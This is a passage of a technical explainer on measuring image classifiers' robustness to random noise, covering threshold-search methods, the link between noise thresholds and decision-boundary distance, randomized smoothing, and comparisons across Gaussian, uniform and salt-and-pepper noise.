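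Even with correct noise, the search would still have a problem, because one random draw decides which half of the range it keeps at each step. Suppose a tester runs a halving search on the linear classifier, drawing new Gaussian noise for each test and starting with a range from 0 to 2δ. The first test, at δ, has a 16% chance of flipping the label. In the other 84% of cases, the search moves to the upper half and never tests a level below δ again. The median result is about 1.7δ, or about 2.9δ if the starting range is 0 to 4δ.

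The starting range changes the measured threshold by more than half, and extra halvings do not correct this because they only refine a position that the early draws have largely fixed. A fine sweep with new draws tends to stop at low noise levels because the label has many chances to flip there, while halving tends to end at high noise levels because most single draws leave the label unchanged.

Halving is valid when two conditions hold:

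- A repeated test at the same level gives the same answer.
- The label, or the flip share compared with q, crosses over once within the range and does not cross back.

Reducing the contrast of an image meets the first condition because it involves no randomness. Foolbox offers both kinds of search for it, one with 15 halvings and one with 1,000 equal steps. The 15 halvings locate the change to within about 1/33,000 of the range, but only if the second condition also holds. If the label changes at low contrast loss and then changes back, halving may miss the first change, while the equal steps will find it unless both changes fall between two neighboring steps.

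A single noise pattern that the tester scales up also meets the first condition. On a linear classifier it meets the second as well, if the label has flipped at the top of the range. The tester should check this before starting, since half of all patterns never flip the label.

A batch of new draws approximately meets the first condition. If each turn is based on 1,000 draws, a wrong turn is likely only at a level where the flip probability is very close to q, and the resulting error is small.

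The second condition can fail even if the tester knows every flip probability exactly. In the earlier example of a label that occupies only a strip between δ and 2δ, the flip probability first reaches 15% at 1.13δ and falls back below 15% near 2δ. A halving search for q = 15% over a range from 0 to 5δ starts at 2.5δ, where the flip probability is 13.3%. Because this is below 15%, the search moves to higher noise levels, where the probability is even lower, and finds no threshold. A coarse sweep over the whole range would reveal the peak, and the tester could then use halving on the noise levels below the peak.

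### Making the result independent of the grid

Taking a fixed number of draws per level and requiring a minimum flip share removes most, but not all, of the grid's influence. For q = 10%, the true threshold on the linear classifier is 0.78δ. Suppose a tester takes 100 new draws at each level and stops at the first level where at least ten flip the label. The median result is 0.8δ with steps of 0.1δ and about 0.68δ with steps of 0.01δ. The finer grid lowers the result because it involves more batches, any of which may contain unusually many flips by chance. With 1,000 draws per level and steps of 0.01δ, the median is about 0.76δ.

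The tester can avoid this remaining error by estimating the flip probability at every level in a chosen range, instead of stopping at the first success, and reading the threshold off the resulting curve. The steps between levels can be large. On the linear classifier, for example, the flip probability is 7.7% at 0.7δ and 10.6% at 0.8δ, and a straight line between these points reaches 10% at 0.78δ, which is correct to two decimal places.

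The number of draws then limits the precision. At q = 10%, the typical error of the estimated threshold is about 0.10δ with 100 draws per level, 0.03δ with 1,000 and 0.01δ with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in draws reduces the error by a factor of about three. With 100 draws per level, steps much smaller than 0.1δ add little precision unless the tester fits a smooth curve through all the points, which combines information from neighbouring levels.

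Another remedy is to draw 100 noise patterns once, store them or their random seed, and scale the same patterns to every level. On a linear classifier, a pattern that flips the label at one scale also flips it at every larger scale, so the share of patterns that flip the label never falls as the noise level rises. A finer grid then only reduces rounding error. A different set of 100 patterns would still give a slightly different threshold, with the same typical error of about 0.10δ at q = 10%.

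Salt-and-pepper noise has no pattern to scale, but the tester can still reuse the same random numbers at every noise level. Perceptron's code draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, then turns the pixel black if the number is below p/2 and white if it is at least 1 − p/2. If these numbers stay the same as p rises, each level keeps all the specks from the level before and can only add more.

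With reused patterns the tester can also apply halving to the batch as a whole, as long as the flip share crosses q only once. The approximate costs are:

| Method | Model calls per image | Model calls for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| One new draw at each of 10,000 levels, stopping at the first flip | up to 10,000 | up to 10 million |
| 1,000 new draws at each of 20 levels | 20,000 | 20 million |
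| 100 reused patterns at each of 20 levels | 2,000 | 2 million |
| 100 reused patterns, ten halvings | 1,000 | 1 million |

On a machine that classifies 1,000 images per second, 20 million calls take about five and a half hours and a million take 17 minutes. A fine sweep with single draws can therefore take longer than a method whose result doesn't depend on the grid. It is often sensible to sample in two stages, first with 100 draws at each of 20 levels to find roughly where the flip share reaches q and whether it later falls, then with 1,000 draws at each of three levels around that point. This takes 5,000 calls per image.

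### Reporting an interval

If a fixed noise pattern leaves the label unchanged at 0.3 and flips it at 0.4, the tester can report the threshold as "between 0.3 and 0.4". The first flip for that pattern lies in this interval unless the label flipped and flipped back between two lower tested levels.

The same notation is misleading for a sweep with one new draw per level, because the interval then reflects only the step size and the chance outcome of the draws. If the label stays the same for a draw at σ = 0.30 and flips at 0.31, the flip probabilities at the two levels are probably almost equal, and a second sweep might stop at 0.2 or 0.4.

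For a threshold based on a flip share, the interval should reflect the number of draws. With 1,000 draws per level and q = 10%, two standard errors around 0.78δ give a range from about 0.71δ to 0.85δ. For a censored image, whose label survives the whole sweep, the tester can report only a lower bound, such as "above 0.577" for the Gaussian sweep in Perceptron. If the sweep used one draw per noise level, that bound means only that none of those draws flipped the label.

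Rauber and colleagues ask users of Foolbox to report the version number, the set of images, the methods, any non-default settings, the criterion for success and the distance measure. A tester reporting a noise threshold also needs to give the grid of levels, the number of draws at each level, the required flip share and whether the noise patterns were reused. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether thresholds of 0.63δ and 1.1δ come from different classifiers or from the same classifier on different grids.

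## How does the threshold relate to the distance to the decision boundary?

If the decision boundary is flat, the noise threshold σ is proportional to the boundary distance δ, which is the length of the shortest perturbation of the whole image that changes the label. With a required flip share of q = 1.5%, the threshold is σ = 0.46δ. The noise at this threshold is about 13 times as long as δ on an MNIST digit and about 179 times as long on a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, because σ is the typical change to just one pixel value.

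### Why random noise has to be so long

The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all D values. With Gaussian noise, the squared change to each value averages σ², so the squared length averages Dσ². The length itself is close to σ√D and hardly varies between draws. On an MNIST digit, it is 28σ, give or take about 0.7σ.

As in the earlier calculation for a linear classifier, only the component of the noise that points towards the boundary can flip the label. This component has standard deviation σ, the same as the change to a single pixel value, so it is typically 1/√D of the noise's length.

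In 1.5% of draws, this component exceeds 2.17σ. Setting 2.17σ equal to δ gives σ = 0.46δ, and multiplying by √D gives the length of the noise. These figures are calculations for a flat boundary without clipping:

| Image | D | √D | σ at the threshold | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 28 | 0.46δ | 13δ |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 55 | 0.46δ | 26δ |
| Colour photograph, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 388 | 0.46δ | 179δ |

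Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear model with a 1% error rate under noise at σ = 0.1, whose decision boundary is 0.23 from the input. A typical noise vector has a length of 0.17 in three dimensions, which is less than the distance to the boundary, and 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, which is more than 20 times that distance.

Extra dimensions make flips rarer only if the total length of the noise stays fixed. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove a limit for noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius L around an image with a flat boundary at distance δ:

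P(flip) ≤ ½ (1 − δ²/L²)^(D/2).

For noise ten times as long as the shortest label-changing perturbation, the limit on the share of draws that change the label is about 1% when D = 784 and about one in ten million when D = 3,072. If σ stays fixed instead, the noise gets longer as D grows, and the probability of changing the label stays the same.

### From flat boundaries to curved ones

Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, so the √D relation needs a further assumption, which Fawzi and colleagues supplied in 2016. They start with a linear classifier, where the shortest move along a random direction, forwards or backwards, that changes the label is of order δ√D with high probability.

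The constants in this result are loose. If each side of the bound may fail with a probability of about 5%, the distance for a two-label linear classifier can be anywhere from 0.31 to 33 times δ√D. Much of this range is unavoidable because some directions run almost parallel to the boundary. An exact calculation for high dimensions gives a range of 0.51 to 16 times δ√D for the middle 90% of directions.

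Noise can also be partly random and partly chosen. In this case, an opponent takes m random directions and finds the shortest combination of them that changes the label. Its length is about δ√(D/m), where δ is the distance to the decision boundary and D is the number of input dimensions. If m is 1% of D, this is only about 10δ, however large the image is. A classifier can therefore withstand purely random noise and still fail when an opponent controls a small fraction of the directions.

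The √(D/m) relation still holds for a curved boundary if the curvature is small enough. The maximum permitted curvature is proportional to m/D. Curvature at a given point is measured by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it there, so a large ball means a nearly flat boundary.

A rough calculation shows why this condition is so strict. A boundary with radius of curvature R bends by about ℓ²/2R over a sideways distance ℓ. At the threshold for q = 1.5%, the noise moves the image sideways by about 0.46δ√D. To keep the bend below a tenth of δ, R must be at least about 830δ for an MNIST digit and 160,000δ for the large photograph. These figures assume that the boundary bends equally in all directions. If it bends towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, the effects partly cancel under random noise.

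Fawzi and colleagues tested the relation on four networks, using 1,000 images for each. They divided the measured length by the predicted length, δ√(D/m), and obtained averages between 1.00 and 1.10 for values of m from D/4 to D/100. The spread was largest for a small MNIST network at m = D/100, with a standard deviation of 0.34.

These results support the relation for partly chosen noise, but the smallest m tested on the large photographs was about 1,500. Purely random noise has m = 1, which requires a much flatter boundary. The evidence on curvature was also indirect, because the quantity in the theorem is hard to estimate in high dimensions. The paper instead used two-dimensional slices through the boundary, which showed little bending except where the regions of several labels met. The curvature in these slices satisfied the paper's condition for m around D/1,000.

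### The locally flat boundary and other kinds of noise

Franceschi and colleagues connect the required flip share to δ. For Gaussian noise of equal strength on every pixel value, a linear classifier and q below one third, their bounds are

√(1 / (2 ln(1/q))) ≤ σ_q/δ ≤ √(1 / (1 − √(3q))).

At q = 1.5% this places the threshold between 0.35δ and 1.13δ, and the exact value is 0.46δ.

The result extends to neural networks if we assume that the boundary is *locally approximately flat*. This assumption uses two parallel planes, at distances (1 − γ)δ and (1 + γ)δ from the image. Within some radius η of the image, every point before the nearer plane must keep the original label, and every point beyond the farther plane must have a different one. The boundary can take any shape between the planes, including sharp corners. With γ = 0.2, the threshold at q = 1.5% lies between 0.37δ and 0.55δ, provided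 that practically all the noise stays within η of the image.

"Locally" covers a large region here, since η must be at least as long as the noise. For a large photograph, the boundary has to stay between the planes over a region hundreds of times wider than δ. The condition can have a few exceptions, because the results still hold if it is true with high probability.

The theorem for other noise families uses a general measure of size. The p-norm of a perturbation r is

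‖r‖_p = (Σ|rᵢ|^p)^(1/p).

The ordinary length is the case p = 2. As p goes to infinity, the norm becomes the largest change to any single value, so noise drawn uniformly from all perturbations with a limited ∞-norm is uniform noise on every pixel value. For a linear classifier with weights w, the threshold divided by the p-norm of the smallest label-changing perturbation is of the order of

D^(1/p) · ‖w‖_p′ / ‖w‖₂, where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1.

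For p = 2, this factor is √D for any weights. For uniform noise, it is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which depends on how the classifier spreads its weights across pixels. A classifier that uses only one pixel has a factor of 1, because noise on the other pixels doesn't affect its output. Equal weights on all pixels give √D, and weights in a random direction give about 0.80√D. For p = 1, which produces sparse noise, random weights give about √(2D ln D). For a neural network, the direction of steepest change in the score at the nearest boundary point replaces w.

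### How well the predictions worked

Franceschi and colleagues first tested a linear classifier that separates the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with 84% accuracy. They used 1,000 test images, q = 1.5% and a range of values of p. One formula, with a fitted constant of 0.72, closely matched the measured thresholds for every p. At p = 2, it gives a noise length of 0.51δ√D, while the exact calculation gives 0.46δ√D.

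They then applied the formula to VGG-19, a deep convolutional network, on 200 ImageNet photographs. They kept the constant from the MNIST experiment, which made this a harder test. The formula requires the distance to the boundary, which nobody can calculate exactly for such a network, so they estimated it by searching for adversarial perturbations. The formula again predicted the measured thresholds accurately.

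Another experiment used the formula to predict how coarsely VGG-19's input images can be quantized. Suppose someone can flip the label of a 224 by 224 colour image by raising or lowering each value by 0.1 of a grey level (on the scale from 0 to 255), but not by less. The formula then predicts that rounding the values in steps of about 32 grey levels will usually leave the label unchanged. Steps of that size leave about eight levels, or 3 bits per value.

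On 8,000 ImageNet photographs, the predictions were a good approximation of the number of bits actually needed, even though the rounding errors did not exactly match the uniform noise in the theory. The errors differed because the rounding method used unequal steps and dithering, which scatters the errors to make the picture look better. Most images kept their label at a coarse setting such as 3 bits.

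The prediction failed in part for noise that depended on the image. In this test, Gaussian noise was added only to nearly white pixels and scaled so that every image received the same total amount. With q = 15%, the theory predicted a threshold length between ½δ√D and 2δ√D. The results for 30,000 photographs roughly matched it, but the thresholds of images with many white pixels could exceed the upper limit.

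Franceschi and colleagues suggest that the direction of the boundary was not random with respect to the noisy pixels, because white pixels often belong to the background. If a classifier gives the background little weight, noise there barely moves the image towards the boundary, so the threshold rises. The √D relation can therefore fail even when the boundary is flat, if the noise is concentrated on pixels with unusually low or high weight.

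### Newer measurements of the boundary

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured curvature directly instead of judging it from slices. The study used ResNets, a common family of convolutional networks, trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 test images, the researchers searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, so the boundary is close to an image in many directions.

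They also measured the boundary's curvature around 50 images. At every point they examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. The curvature was notably larger in the adversarial directions than in random ones. This supports using the flat approximation for noise thresholds, because random noise has only a small component in any 50 chosen directions out of 3,072. In ordinarily trained networks the average curvature tended to be negative, which in their convention means that the boundary bends away from the image. Such a bend raises the noise threshold above 0.46δ.

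Training affected the decision boundary more than architecture did. *Adversarial training*, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, moved the boundary farther from the images and made it flatter. Changing the architecture had little effect on the curvature, but the main comparison was between two ResNets, so it provides little evidence about vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

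Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, studied six ImageNet models, including two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. They joined four images with the same label into a closed loop and tried to fill it with a surface on which the label never changed. All 6,000 attempts succeeded at the resolution they used. This suggests that the region belonging to a label has no holes, but such a region can still have a strongly curved boundary. They point out that the local shape of the boundary near an image is a separate question.

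A tester can check the flat approximation on any model by measuring thresholds at two flip shares. If there is a single flat boundary, the threshold for q = 15% is 2.09 times the threshold for q = 1.5%. If two flat boundaries lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the image, the ratio is 1.69. If the measured ratio is far from 2.09, the tester should not use the simple formula to convert the threshold into a distance. A ratio near 2.09 is weaker evidence that the approximation holds, since random draws can miss a small region with another label close to the image.

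### What a high threshold says about adversarial weakness

Suppose a large colour photograph has a threshold of σ = 0.2 at q = 1.5%, which is plainly visible noise. If the boundary is flat, the distance δ is 2.17 × 0.2 = 0.43. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, changes each one by about 0.0011, or less than a third of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. An image can therefore have a high noise threshold and still have an adversarial perturbation that nobody could see.

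Sutton and colleagues measured this contrast on several datasets. They trained networks to tell two classes apart, found an adversarial perturbation for each image where they could, and tried 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long. For ImageNet, they used two ready-made 1,000-label networks and 20,480 images. The table gives the share of adversarially vulnerable test images whose predicted label at least one random perturbation changed. For the two-class networks, this share is the median over several pairs of classes.

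| Dataset | Up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | – | – | 1.4% |

The figures use a lenient rule, since one changed prediction in 2,000 draws is enough. In one CIFAR-10 example at the largest size, the noise changed the prediction for a picture of a cat in 4.15% of draws and for a picture of an aeroplane in 0.2%.

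These flips are rare but far more common than a flat boundary at the measured adversarial distance would produce. With such a boundary on CIFAR-10, noise ten times as long as δ should flip the label in about one draw in 70 million, so 2,000 draws should almost never find a flip. The measured distances were probably too long, because the attack tried 256 lengths along only one direction per image, which gives only an upper limit on δ. If the boundary near the cat is flat, a flip share of 4.15% means that it lies at about 0.31 times the length of the attack perturbation. The random noise would then be about 32 times as long as the shortest label-changing perturbation, rather than ten times.

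Sutton and colleagues also show that the contrast depends on a margin between the images and the boundary. In one of their theoretical models, two classes each fill half of a ball, with the boundary between the flat faces. If a gap separates the halves, the chance that random noise of fixed length flips a label falls towards zero as the dimension rises. If the halves touch, the chance stays above a fixed value, because the typical distance from an image to the boundary shrinks at about the same rate as the noise's component towards the boundary.

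### Why noise errors and adversarial errors are still linked

Ford and colleagues argue that errors on noisy images and adversarial errors have the same cause. For each test image, they compared σ, the noise level that produces a 1% error rate, with δ, the distance to the nearest error an attack could find. Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images lay near the line that a linear model predicts, δ = 2.33σ. The attack searched only up to a distance of 1, so the comparison does not cover images with more distant boundaries.

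This agrees with the findings of Sutton and colleagues. The ratio of noise length to boundary distance δ is large because D is large, but for a given D and a flat boundary the ratio is the same for every image, so doubling δ doubles the threshold. A noise threshold can therefore rank images or models by their adversarial distance, even though the noise is much longer than that distance.

Part of the link holds for a boundary of any shape. Let μ be a classifier's error rate under Gaussian noise of level σ around an image. If μ is below 50%, the median distance from a *noisy* copy of the image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For this median distance to exceed 0.5 at σ = 0.1, the error rate must be below about three in ten million. The limit applies only to the noisy copies, and the clean image can be farther from an error.

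Training can change the ratio between the noise threshold and the boundary distance. In the experiments of Ford and colleagues, training on noisy images had more effect on the threshold, while adversarial training had more effect on the distance. An adversarially trained MNIST network was a clear exception to the link between the two. It resisted small adversarial perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise, so comparing noise thresholds would have missed its improvement.

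The two groups also disagreed about training with noise. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved adversarial robustness, while Sutton and colleagues found that it had little effect on CIFAR-10 and reduced accuracy. Part of the difference may come from how they measured robustness. Sutton and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if any attack of length up to 5 succeeded, so their count could stay the same even if the successful attacks became longer.

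Noise tests can still expose a defence that does not work. Some published defences only made errors harder for standard attacks to find, without moving them farther from the original images. Ford and colleagues tested several of these defences on ImageNet and found that they did not improve robustness to Gaussian noise. Such a result is a reason to suspect a defence, but the MNIST exception means it does not prove that the defence has failed.

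### Estimating the flip probability without thousands of draws

The same geometry gives a shortcut for measuring robustness to noise, which is to approximate the network near the image with a linear classifier. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses this approximation to estimate average-case robustness, the probability that a noisy image keeps its label. This equals 1 minus the flip probability.

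With two labels, the method needs only the lead g of the predicted label's score over the other and the length ‖∇g‖ of its gradient, which measures how fast the lead can change as the image changes. The estimated distance to the boundary is g/‖∇g‖, and the estimated robustness is

Φ(g / (σ‖∇g‖)).

If the lead is 3 and the gradient has length 10, the distance is about 0.3 and the threshold at q = 1.5% is about 0.14.

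With more than two labels, adding the flip probabilities for each wrong label would count draws that cross several boundaries more than once. Suppose two wrong labels have flat boundaries at distance δ and the noise level is 0.46δ, so that each boundary alone would give 1.5% flips. The share of draws that cross at least one boundary is 2.98% if the boundaries are at right angles and 1.5% if they coincide. Han and colleagues handle the overlap with a normal distribution in C − 1 dimensions, where C is the number of labels, that accounts for the angles between the boundaries.

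The simplest estimator uses the scores and gradients at the clean image. A second one averages them over a few noisy copies, which makes the linear approximation more accurate at higher noise levels. Its estimates stabilized after about five copies, while direct counting needed about 10,000 draws. For 50 CIFAR-10 images on a graphics processor, direct counting took almost 20 minutes, the simple estimator two seconds and the averaged one six seconds.

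The estimates are exact for linear models. For other models, they become less accurate as σ rises, because a linear approximation fits a smaller part of the region that the noise covers. They were accurate over a wider range of noise levels for networks that Han and colleagues had trained to be more robust. It makes sense to estimate the threshold with the shortcut first, then count actual flips at a few noise levels around it.

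The network's confidence score is not a good substitute, because it is a single number for the clean image and doesn't change with σ. It was also a poor estimate of robustness in the reported tests.

### Why the guaranteed radius belongs to another classifier

Randomized smoothing also turns a flip probability into a distance. The guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* applies, however, to the smoothed classifier, which outputs the most likely label under Gaussian noise, and not to the original network f. For any number of labels, the guaranteed radius is

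R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. With p_A = 80% and p_B = 10%, the radius is 1.06σ.

The proof places no conditions on f, so f itself can have an error much closer to the image than the guaranteed radius. Suppose f labels an image "cat" and gives the same label everywhere except in a thin strip between distances 0.100 and 0.101 from the image, where the label is "dog". At σ = 0.25, only about 0.15% of draws land in the strip, too few to affect the majority vote. The guaranteed radius for the smoothed classifier is then 0.74, but an attacker who aims at the strip can change f's label with a perturbation of length 0.1.

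If the threshold at q = 1.5% is σ, the tested classifier's boundary is therefore 2.17σ from the image, provided that the boundary is flat. If the flip probability at that σ is exactly 1.5%, the smoothed classifier's label also cannot change within 2.17σ of the image, whatever the shape of the boundary. A tester who estimates the flip probability from random draws has to allow for sampling error. Even if none of 100,000 draws flips the label, the tester can guarantee a radius of at most about 3.8σ with 99.9% confidence.

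The smoothed classifier needs many model calls for each answer, and stronger noise reduces its accuracy. On ImageNet, a version with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of images correctly, and for 49% of images the correct answer was guaranteed within a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, it classified 44% correctly, and for 12% the correct answer was guaranteed within a radius of 3.

Sutton and colleagues object that methods based on random noise may need a number of draws that grows exponentially with the dimension to find even one flip. This is a strong objection to using noise of a fixed length to search for adversarial weaknesses, but a weaker one to the smoothing guarantee, which does not require a flip. At a given σ, the guaranteed radius is larger when flips are rarer.

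## Can Gaussian, salt-and-pepper and uniform thresholds be compared?

A tester cannot compare thresholds from different noise families directly, because σ, a and p measure different things. The Gaussian level σ is a typical change, the uniform level a is the largest possible change, and the salt-and-pepper level p is a share of pixels. Gaussian and uniform thresholds become roughly comparable when both are converted to the RMS change, the square root of the average squared change per pixel value. Salt-and-pepper thresholds remain harder to compare, because this noise changes a few pixels by a large amount and lowers the image's contrast.

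### Converting noise levels to RMS change

For Gaussian noise, the average squared change is the variance σ², so the RMS change is σ. For uniform noise between −a and a, the average squared change is a²/3, so the RMS change is a/√3, or about 0.58a.

Salt-and-pepper noise turns a pixel of value x black with probability p/2, which changes it by x, and white with probability p/2, which changes it by 1 − x. The RMS change is therefore

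√( p(x² + (1 − x)²) / 2 ).

At a nominal level of 0.1, Gaussian noise has an RMS pixel change of 0.10 and uniform noise 0.058. For salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.1, the RMS change is 0.16 for a mid-grey pixel and 0.22 for a black or white one, which can change by more.

For a whole image, the average squared change is p(¼ + v), where v is the average squared distance of the pixel values from mid-grey. Across CIFAR-10, v is about 0.064, so p = 0.1 gives an RMS change of about 0.18. MNIST digits are mostly black, so v is about 0.23 and the same p gives an RMS change of about 0.22. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 produces the same RMS change as uniform noise with a = 0.173, or as salt-and-pepper noise with p = 0.032 on a typical CIFAR-10 photograph and p = 0.021 on a typical MNIST digit.

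The RMS change grows in proportion to σ and a, but only with the square root of p. If one classifier has a salt-and-pepper threshold of 0.04 and another has 0.01, the first withstands four times as many specks but only twice the RMS change.

### What clipping removes

These conversions ignore clipping, which cancels every negative change to a black pixel. For Gaussian noise, this halves the pixel's average squared change, so the RMS change falls from σ to σ/√2. Clipping also halves the average squared change for uniform noise, but it does not affect salt-and-pepper noise. The table gives the RMS change of a single pixel when the noise level is 0.1.

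| Noise | Mid-grey pixel | Black pixel, before clipping | Black pixel, after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, a = 0.1 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.041 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| Salt-and-pepper, p = 0.1 | 0.158 | 0.224 | 0.224 |

Clipping also limits how strong additive noise can get. On a mid-grey pixel, Gaussian noise at σ = 1 causes an RMS change of 0.43, and no σ can raise it above 0.5. Extremely strong Gaussian noise turns nearly every pixel black or white with equal probability, which is salt-and-pepper noise at p = 1. Thresholds of σ = 2 and σ = 4 therefore represent similar amounts of noise after clipping.

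The exact rescaling by Rauber and Bethge corrects for these losses. Each pixel value has a limited amount of room: 1 − x if the noise raises it and x if the noise lowers it. When a tester multiplies a noise pattern d by a scale η, the squared length of the change after clipping is

Σ min(η²dᵢ², roomᵢ²).

Each term increases linearly with η² until the pixel value reaches the end of its range, then stays constant, so the sum is piecewise linear in η². The algorithm sorts the pixel values by the η² at which they reach that limit, finds the segment that contains the intended squared length, and solves for η.

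Suppose two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.5, the pattern raises both equally, and the intended length is 0.3. Without clipping, each would rise by 0.212. The first pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it is clipped at 1, so the actual length would be 0.23. Raising η to 0.283 gives changes of 0.1 and 0.283, for a combined length of 0.3.

Foolbox offers this correction for Gaussian and uniform noise in its "clipping-aware" methods. The tester sets the length of the whole change, which is the RMS change times √D. Salt-and-pepper noise doesn't need the correction, and the documentation lists no clipping-aware method for it. The tester still has to find the p that gives the same length.

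The correction suits comparisons between noise families because it gives every image the same RMS change. It is less suitable for imitating a camera whose noise has a fixed σ, because it adjusts σ for each image. On an entirely black image, for example, it has to raise σ from 0.1 to about 0.14 to reach an RMS change of 0.1.

### Salt-and-pepper noise lowers contrast

Averaged over many draws, salt-and-pepper noise turns a pixel of value x into

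(1 − p)x + p/2.

With salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.1, a white pixel averages 0.95, a black one 0.05 and a mid-grey one 0.5, so the average noisy image is the original with 10% less contrast. Gaussian and uniform noise leave the average unchanged except where pixel values are clipped. For example, clipping raises the average of a black pixel to 0.04 under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1.

This pull towards grey accounts for a small part of the squared change, 5% on a black pixel at p = 0.1. It can still matter more than the scatter, because it has the same direction in every draw. On a typical CIFAR-10 photograph at p = 0.1, the pull moves the average noisy image a distance of 1.4 towards plain grey. The scatter has a length of about 9.7, but its component in any one direction is typically about 0.18 if the noise is applied to each value independently. If the decision boundary lies in the direction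 of plain grey, the pull moves the image about eight times as far towards it as the scatter typically does.

The pull towards grey can also make more than 50% of draws flip the label, which unclipped Gaussian noise cannot do with two labels and a flat boundary. If the image is 1 unit from the boundary and plain grey is 4 units beyond it, the average salt-and-pepper image crosses the boundary at p = 0.2, and most draws flip the label at higher noise levels. If plain grey has the same label as the image, the average image never crosses the boundary.

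A tester can check for this effect by lowering the contrast without adding noise. Foolbox's contrast-reduction methods move pixel values towards mid-grey by default. If the label flips after a 10% loss of contrast alone, the tester can learn little about sensitivity to specks from a salt-and-pepper threshold near p = 0.1.

### Noise shared across colour channels

By default, Foolbox's salt-and-pepper noise replaces the red, green and blue values of a pixel together rather than separately. The RMS change is the same either way. At p = 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 photograph, replacing the values together turns about 102 of the 1,024 pixels black or white. Replacing them separately also changes a tenth of the values, but spreads the changes over about 277 pixels.

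The choice between shared and separate noise affects the threshold. Suppose a linear classifier gives the three colour values of each pixel equal weight, so that it responds only to brightness. Under shared noise, the three changes to a grey pixel add up, and the score varies √3 times as much as under separate noise. Ignoring the pull towards grey, separate noise needs about three times the p, or √3 times the σ in the Gaussian case, to have the same effect. If each pixel's three weights instead add up to zero, so that the classifier responds only to colour, shared noise on a grey pixel has no effect. Two salt-and-pepper thresholds may therefore not be comparable even if they have the same p and the same RMS change.

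### A comparison at σ = 0.1 and p = 0.10

Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, tested two CIFAR-10 classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, under several kinds of noise. The tests were one application of their method for visualising how a network groups images internally. They used 200 test images, 20 from each class, and measured accuracy at one level of each kind of noise rather than finding thresholds. The table gives their results. Poisson noise imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor.

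| Noise | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| Uniform, half-width not given | 76.0% | 93.0% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 63.0% | 91.5% |
| Poisson | 10.0% | 89.5% |
| Salt-and-pepper, p = 0.10 | 10.0% | 62.0% |

Salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.10 changes an image more than Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1, which may partly explain why it appears far more damaging. Athreya and Rosen point out that it lowered the transformer's accuracy by 34 percentage points "despite affecting only 10% of pixels", and suggest that sudden, high-contrast changes are especially disruptive. But on a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, p = 0.10 produces about 1.8 times the RMS change of σ = 0.1 and about three times the squared change. A fair match for σ = 0.1 would have been p = 0.032, which replaces about 33 pixels instead of 102.

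Gaussian noise was not tested at σ = 0.18, so the effect of matching the RMS change can only be estimated roughly. If the share of correct answers that survive falls exponentially with σ, ResNet-50 would score about 48% at σ = 0.18. If the share falls exponentially with σ², the score would be about 30%. The mismatch in RMS change would then explain between 15 and 33 points of the 53-point gap between the two noises. For the transformer, the same calculation gives 88% or 83%, which would explain only 3 to 9 points of a 29.5-point gap.

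The ResNet-50 result needs checking before anyone interprets the rest of its gap. The network classified exactly 20 of 200 images correctly under both salt-and-pepper and Poisson noise, probably because it gave all or nearly all of them one label. With ten equally common classes, a network that gives every image the same label scores exactly 10%, which is chance level, while random guessing would produce exactly 20 correct answers only about 9% of the time. Accuracy at chance level cannot show whether p = 0.10 is slightly or far above the level at which the network fails.

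The Poisson result is also odd. Poisson noise lowered the transformer's accuracy by only two points more than Gaussian noise did, yet ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 89.5% to chance. A scaling error is one possible cause. The published settings give the salt-and-pepper extremes as 0 and 255, while σ = 0.1 makes sense only on a scale from 0 to 1. In an image scaled from 0 to 1, a value of 255 would be far larger than any normal pixel value. The transformer's 62.0% accuracy suggests that its images did not have this fault. ResNet-50's predicted labels and the range of its input values would show whether a scaling error caused its drop.

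In the same work, Athreya and Rosen also tested the transformer on CIFAR-10-C, a public set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Under Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 88.7% at the lowest severity and 68.3% at the highest. The code that generated CIFAR-10-C uses σ = 0.04 and σ = 0.10 for these severities. The network therefore scored 68.3% on CIFAR-10-C and 91.5% in the other test at what looks like the same noise level.

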